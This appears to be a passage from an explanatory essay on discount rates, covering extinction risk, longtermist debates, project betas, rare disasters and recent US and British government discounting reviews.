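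However, the answer depends on the list of discount rates, especially the lowest, because mistakes look far more expensive at low rates. In one illustration, unchecked climate change costs 42 per cent of the present value of future world output at a 1 per cent rate, but 0.79 per cent at 5 per cent. DeCanio and colleagues use 1 per cent as their lowest rate, partly because their problem has no solution at zero.

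### From discount rates to extinction

Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. They generally reject pure time preference, but many accept a discount for the possibility that there will be no future people. If the hazard rate of extinction is a constant h, humanity survives t years with probability e^(−ht), which has the same form as a discount factor. Stern's δ of 0.1 per cent was a discount of this kind. According to Greaves, Stern accepted the ethical case for a zero rate of pure time preference and added the 0.1 per cent for the yearly risk of extinction.

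Nobody knows the hazard rate, so Weitzman's averaging applies. Suppose the rate is constant and equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 per cent a year. The expected length of the future is one divided by the hazard rate, which is 1,000 years in the safe case and 100 years in the dangerous one, for an average of 550 years. Using the average hazard of 0.55 per cent gives only 182 years. Gollier's 2004 objection doesn't apply here, because the chance of surviving 1,000 years is the average of 36.8 per cent and almost zero, and nobody has to decide what a dollar is worth in each case.

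But the gain from averaging depends on the hazard staying low in the safe case. If it rose from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent after 200 years, the expected future would fall from 550 years to 182, and the whole gain would disappear.

*The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that the hazard will never become negligible, because old threats linger, new ones appear, and dangerous technologies get cheaper. It uses a long-run hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, reached after two riskier centuries, and calculates that humanity can expect another 8,200 years. The long-run hazard is a guess, as the post acknowledges. With the post's other figures unchanged, even a 1 per cent chance that this hazard is 1 in a million a year would roughly double humanity's expected future.

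Carl Shulman made this kind of objection in a comment on the post. He gives seven reasons to expect the hazard to approach zero within a few centuries. For example, cheap detection and sterilisation could stop biological threats, and AI systems could enforce treaties for billions of years. Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a state. Citing Weitzman, he argues that anyone who expects a short future must be more than 99 per cent confident that humanity won't reach it.

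### Does a longer future make prevention more valuable?

The philosopher David Thorstad gives a reason to doubt that averaging is enough in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv, whatever r is, so even eliminating it would be worth only the value of one century. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

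Uncertainty about r does not change this, because the average of fv over all possible values of r is still fv. Averaging does help the longtermist argument if the intervention removes a fixed amount of risk, such as one percentage point, because its value is then inversely proportional to r. But a longtermist who thinks the risk is high today, and that we can cut it by some fraction, needs to assume instead that the risk will later fall. This hypothesis is called the "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

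If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent afterwards, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. (Thorstad writes 160 in his text, but his table and formula give 16.) If the 20 per cent risk lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, the cut is worth about a tenth of a century.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a fall in risk and finds none of them conclusive. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would reduce risk by the large factor required. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who consider the risk high blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord estimates this century's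 risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. Even Rendall (2024), who criticizes Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that humanity's long-run prospects are poor without "a real game-changer".

Shulman's comment replied to the forum post, but it also applies to Thorstad. Longtermists only have to show that risk has a reasonable chance of falling, not that it will fall. "Inconclusive" arguments are compatible with a 10 per cent chance of the two-century version. With Thorstad's figures, that chance makes the cut worth about 1.7 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk never falls.

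They don't establish one, however. As with the lower tail of economic growth, a small probability that nobody can check determines nearly the whole answer. They also don't engage with each other on what may be the most important point, because Shulman relies on the argument that artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period, while Thorstad explicitly sets it aside.

### A rate for dollars is not a rate for people

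Hazard rates and consumption discount rates are easy to confuse because they enter the formulas in the same way. The Ramsey rule discounts a dollar for a rich person because it does them less good than it would do a poorer person, but it does not follow that the rich person's death is less bad. At a 4 per cent rate, a dollar in 100 years counts for about 2 cents. Applying that factor to future people's lives would make those lives count for less because the people living them are better off.

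In any case, the derivation does not allow this step. Greaves points out that the standard framework takes population size as given and measures only small changes to an existing path of consumption. Gollier and Weitzman likewise restrict their result to small investments. Extinction reduces the population to zero, so it violates both the assumption of a given population and the restriction to small changes.

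With γ = 2, Gollier's wellbeing function is U(C) = −1/C, which is negative at every level of consumption. Taken literally, it implies that extinction would be an improvement, because an empty world has a value of zero. The fix is to add a constant chosen so that U is zero for a life that is only just worth living. The constant does not affect any discount rate, because it does not change the value of an extra dollar, but it determines how bad extinction is. Choosing it is a problem for population ethics that data on growth or interest rates cannot settle. Once it is chosen, the discount rate for whole future lives is the hazard rate, plus δ for anyone who accepts pure time preference.

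### Does fear of extinction make people impatient?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare the yearly probability of extinction, M, with an individual's ordinary yearly probability of death, m. A selfish person multiplies next year's wellbeing by (1 − M)(1 − m), so the two risks have the same effect. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants multiplies it by (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. In a stable population, births offset ordinary deaths but cannot offset extinction, so only 1 − M is left.

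Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. They allow one exception, for people who believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. This exception is very large, because the whole purpose of such a measure is to lower the risk. The paradox applies more clearly to other long-term investments, such as a dam or a pension fund, which lose value if nobody is left to use them.

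The argument still has some merit. Halving a permanent hazard of 0.1 per cent a year adds 1,000 years to the expected future, while halving a hazard of 1 per cent adds only 100. This is consistent with Thorstad's point that there is less to save in a dangerous world. But the model derives discount factors and contains no decision about prevention, so it cannot show how people would respond.

### Who uses the book?

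In these debates, longtermists mostly use Weitzman's argument rather than Gollier's book. Shulman cites only Weitzman, and another forum user quoted Greaves to point out that Gollier had reached the opposite result from an equally plausible starting point. Thorstad's brief discussion of discounting refers to Greaves and the economist Partha Dasgupta.

The main exception is Greaves, whose survey cites the book on impartiality between generations, infinite futures, declining rates and the rising relative value of environmental goods. But the survey is about climate policy, where the population is fixed and the framework fits. Gollier has also had direct contact with longtermist researchers, and in 2023 he lectured at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre for research on such questions.

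## Valuing protection against catastrophes in public decisions

The low rates that Gollier recommends for the distant future apply to benefits whose size is certain, which few public projects have. A railway earns more when people are rich and travel often, while a pandemic programme is worth most when a disease has already made people poorer. Gollier would therefore discount these projects at different rates, even if they pay off in the same year and have the same expected benefit.

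### Same average, different value

In the earlier example, the economy will probably grow but has a 10 per cent chance of shrinking by 1 per cent a year. For this economy, Gollier compares the sure 1,000 dollars in a century with two risky projects with the same expected payoff.

| Project | Payoff if the economy grows | Payoff if it shrinks | Value today | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain payoff | $1,000 | $1,000 | $747 | 0.29% |
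| Pays most in the bad future | $500 | $5,500 | $4,068 | −1.40% |
| Pays most in the good future | $1,100 | $100 | $83 | 2.49% |

The second project works like insurance. It is worth four times its expected payoff, and nearly all of that value comes from the one future in ten in which people are poorer than today. The third project is worth a fiftieth as much because it pays mainly when people need the money least.

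The general rule uses a project's beta (β), the percentage change in its benefit when aggregate consumption changes by 1 per cent:

rate = risk-free rate + β × risk premium.

In the table, the insurance project has a β of about −0.7 and the third project about +0.7. Risks unrelated to the economy do not affect the discount rate. For example, a small project whose payoff depends on a coin toss is worth as much as one that pays the same average amount for certain.

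To derive the rule, suppose the benefit is proportional to C^β and log consumption growth is normal with mean μ and volatility σ. The expected benefit then grows at βμ + 0.5β²σ² a year. Each dollar of benefit is weighted by C^(−γ), so the present value changes with the horizon at the rate (β − γ)μ + 0.5(β − γ)²σ². The discount rate is the first expression minus the second:

r = γμ − 0.5γ²σ² + βγσ².

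The first two terms are the risk-free rate from the extended Ramsey rule, and the risk premium is γσ².

Gollier cites American estimates of β of 2.27 for rail transport and −0.32 for hospitals. For benefits 90 years away, he uses a risk-free rate of 2.4 per cent and a premium of 1.8 per cent, which gives 6.49 per cent for railways and 1.82 per cent for hospitals. An expected 1,000 dollars is then worth about 3 dollars today from the railway and 194 from the hospital. (Both inputs correspond to a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point for long-run growth, although Gollier prints 1.1.)

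### Rare disasters

With γ = 2 and ordinary volatility of 3 per cent, the risk premium is only 0.18 per cent, so β would hardly matter. Shares have a β of about 3, so they should return about half a percentage point more than safe assets, but in Western countries they have returned about 6 points more. Safe assets have returned about 1 per cent, far below the predicted 3.82 per cent.

The economist Robert Barro proposed that investors fear disasters too rare to show up in the usual data. In Gollier's version, consumption has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling by half. A sure dollar next year is worth 96 cents today if the year is ordinary and 4 dollars if disaster strikes. The probability-weighted average is 99.3 cents, so the risk-free rate falls to 0.71 per cent.

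Gollier gives the risk premium with disasters included as 2.45 per cent. But under his formula, 2.45 per cent is the whole discount rate for a project with a β of 1, and the premium is 1.74 percentage points. That is still almost ten times the premium without disasters and close to the 2 per cent he infers from markets.

Disasters also cause the discount rate to curve downwards as β moves outside the range from 0 to 1. Gollier warns that the straight-line rule therefore overstates the rate for projects with a β well above 1. The rule also overstates the rate for insurance. With a β of −1, the straight line gives about −1.0 per cent, but the full formula gives −2.5 per cent. An expected 1,000 dollars in 50 years is worth about 1,700 dollars today at the first rate and 3,500 at the second.

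Gollier thinks any serious calibration must include disasters, and the market evidence supports him. The size of their effect on the risk-free rate is much less certain. A 1 per cent yearly risk that consumption halves implies a 63 per cent chance of at least one such disaster in a century. If the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent, the risk-free rate would be 3.5 per cent, close to its level without disaster risk.

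### Is cutting emissions a form of insurance?

The "climate beta" measures how the benefit of cutting emissions varies with future consumption. Its sign depends on why the future might turn out badly.

β is negative if the main uncertainty is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, or how much damage warming does, because a worse climate makes people poorer and each tonne of avoided emissions more valuable. β is positive if the main uncertainty is productivity, because faster growth makes people richer and raises emissions. Damage rises more than proportionally with warming, so these higher emissions also make each avoided tonne more valuable.

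Simon Dietz, Gollier and Louise Kessler (2018) varied both kinds of uncertainty in DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, and found a β close to 1. Gollier attributes this mainly to the model's assumption that climate damage is proportional to GDP. He accepts that β could be much lower if uncertainty about the climate is larger than the three assumed, a possibility the exercise did not test.

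With a risk-free rate of 1 per cent and a risk premium of 2 per cent, an expected 1,000 dollars of avoided damage in a century is worth 368 dollars today if β is 0 and 50 dollars if β is 1. This comparison holds expected damage fixed, but if damage grows with GDP, a higher β also means larger expected damage in a growing economy. At 2 per cent growth, a β of 1 adds about two points a year to the growth of the benefit, which roughly cancels the two points added to the discount rate. A positive climate beta therefore removes the insurance argument for cutting emissions but does not necessarily weaken the overall case.

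### Projects that change the whole economy

All these formulas assume that a project is marginal, meaning too small to change anyone's standard of living noticeably. Gollier's book has a chapter on projects that are not marginal.

Standard discounting values every dollar of a benefit as highly as the first, but each further dollar is worth less because the project has already made the recipients richer. In the shrinking economy above, people in a century consume 37 per cent of today's level. With γ = 2, a project that doubled their consumption would be worth half of what the standard formula gives. The formula also understates large costs, since giving up half of today's consumption reduces welfare by twice as much as it implies. For a project with both features, it would overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by a factor of four.

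Preventing a catastrophe raises a further problem because success changes the discount rate. If a programme could abolish the 1 per cent yearly risk of losing half of consumption, the risk-free rate would rise from 0.71 to 3.82 per cent. Neither rate is right for valuing the programme. The proper method is to compare total expected wellbeing with and without it. Using Gollier's values (γ = 2 and δ = 0) and an unlimited horizon, abolishing the risk would be worth giving up about half of consumption every year for ever. This calculation uses no discount rate, but the result still depends on γ and the assumed probability of disaster.

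### What governments do

France is the only country whose official rate follows the β rule, according to Gollier. It sets a risk-free rate of 1.2 per cent and a premium of 2 per cent for short maturities. In practice, many officials find β hard to estimate and use 3.2 per cent for everything, so a railway and a hospital get the same rate.

The United States has changed its discount rates for federal regulations twice in three years, as *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) describes. From 2003, federal agencies assessed regulations at both 7 per cent, the pre-tax return on private investment, and 3 per cent, the return on government bonds. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget dropped the 7 per cent rate and cut the 3 per cent rate to 2 per cent. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the new guidance and reinstate the 2003 version, so the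 rates in force in 2026 are again 3 and 7 per cent. Freeman and Groom point out that the 3 per cent figure is a 30-year average calculated in 2003. It uses data from before 1975 and none from the past two decades.

At a discount rate of 7 per cent, 1,000 dollars due in a century is worth about 1 dollar today, compared with 52 dollars at 3 per cent and 138 dollars at 2 per cent. Under the 2023 guidance, the preferred way to handle risk was to replace each uncertain benefit with a certain amount of equal value. Gollier doubted that this would work, because officials who left rare disasters out of their forecasts would make almost no adjustment.

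Gollier, Rick van der Ploeg and Jiakun Zheng surveyed 948 economists and found that most wanted governments to take project risk into account. Only 24 per cent favoured a single discount rate for all projects. Yet most respondents would discount climate damage at close to the risk-free rate, which implies a climate beta near zero and contradicts the standard models.

Using a single discount rate encourages too many risky projects and too few that protect against bad times. In his 2021 working paper *The welfare cost of ignoring the beta*, Gollier estimates that the harm is equivalent to a permanent loss of 15 to 45 per cent of consumption, depending on which single rate investors use. This estimate comes from a model economy in which every investor ignores β, so it is a poor guide to how much a finance ministry would gain by changing its own rules.

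### Britain's 2026 review

British officials follow *The Green Book* (2013), HM Treasury's regularly revised manual for assessing public spending. Britain introduced declining discount rates in 2003, before any other country. The rate was 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years, 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. In 2018 the Treasury limited the calculation to 125 years.

The 3.5 per cent discount rate came from δ = 0.5 per cent, γ = 1, growth of 2 per cent and an extra 1 per cent for "catastrophic risk". The last term covered extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. It worked like a hazard rate, so a higher risk of catastrophe reduced the weight given to future benefits.

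In December 2025 the Treasury asked Mark Freeman and Ben Groom to re-examine the rate. Their June 2026 report recommends keeping δ at 0.5 per cent, raising γ to 1.25 and lowering expected growth to 1.5 per cent. It also subtracts 0.5 percentage points for rare disasters. The result is 1.875 per cent, which they round to 2 after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and practice in other countries. Adding a risk premium of 1 per cent for the average project gives a headline rate of 3 per cent.

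The extra 1 per cent therefore remains, but it now compensates for benefits that shrink in bad times, and the possibility of disaster separately lowers the risk-free rate. This is much closer to Gollier's theory than the old rule was. When a project protected people from catastrophe, the old term perversely reduced the project's value as the danger grew.

Freeman and Groom considered giving every project its own β but decided against it because Britain lacks the evidence and officials elsewhere have been slow to use project-specific βs. They make an exception for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks, whose benefits are greatest when society is in severe trouble. These projects would get a premium of −0.5 per cent if the Treasury agrees they qualify.

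| Years from now | Old rate | Recommended standard rate | Recommended insurance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |

Each rate applies only to the years in its row. An expected £1,000 in a century is worth £51 under the old schedule, £78 under the new standard one and £339 under the insurance one. Classifying a project as insurance therefore raises its value far more than the cut in the headline rate does. The insurance discount is still modest. With Gollier's premium of 2 per cent, it corresponds to a β of −0.25, while the project that pays 5,500 dollars in the bad future has a β of −0.7.

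The decline in the discount rate with horizon depends on what Gollier calls parametric uncertainty. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. Only uncertainty about the country's future growth regime produced a substantial decline, of about 0.75 percentage points over a century.

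Beyond 125 years, and for projects large enough to change the economy's growth, Freeman and Groom would abandon standard rates and have officials assess the effects on welfare directly. They would also stop testing how results change with the discount rate, including the existing test with δ = 0, because they want the Treasury to commit to one view of social welfare. Officials would instead show undiscounted costs and benefits over time and discuss fairness between generations separately. Dropping the tests makes decisions more consistent, but it hides how much a long-term result depends on a number that Freeman and Groom call a pragmatic judgement.

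The Treasury adopted the 3 per cent headline rate and updated its manual on 28 October 2026. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years. These totals do not show what ministers decided about the insurance rate.

### Does the case for prevention need a low rate?

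In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis justifies far more spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, without appealing to longtermism. They think democratic governments should rely on that analysis because the longtermist argument would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

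Protection against catastrophes can be valued using what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. Suppose this implies a value of 10 million dollars per life saved, roughly the figure that American agencies use. Suppose also that a programme costing 400 billion dollars would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing all 340 million Americans in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. The programme would save 340,000 lives on average, worth 3.4 trillion dollars. Each American would pay about 1,200 dollars for a reduction in risk worth 10,000 dollars to them. This calculation does not include the value of protecting people who are not yet born.

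Discounting matters little here because the benefits arrive soon. Even if all the deaths it prevents would have come at the end of the decade, the programme would be worth 2.8 trillion dollars at a 2 per cent rate and 1.7 trillion at 7 per cent. If the same deaths were a century away, and a life were still worth 10 million dollars then, the programme would be worth 469 billion at 2 per cent but only 4 billion at 7 per cent, so the choice of rate would decide whether it passed.

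Over a decade, the programme breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 7,000 at a 2 per cent discount rate, or by 1 in 4,300 at 7 per cent. Estimates of the risk differ by far more than these two thresholds do. Ord's figure of 1 in 6 for the century, spread evenly, gives a risk of about 1.8 per cent per decade, and the programme would need to remove less than a fiftieth of that at either rate. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 per decade would reject the programme at either rate, even if it eliminated the risk.
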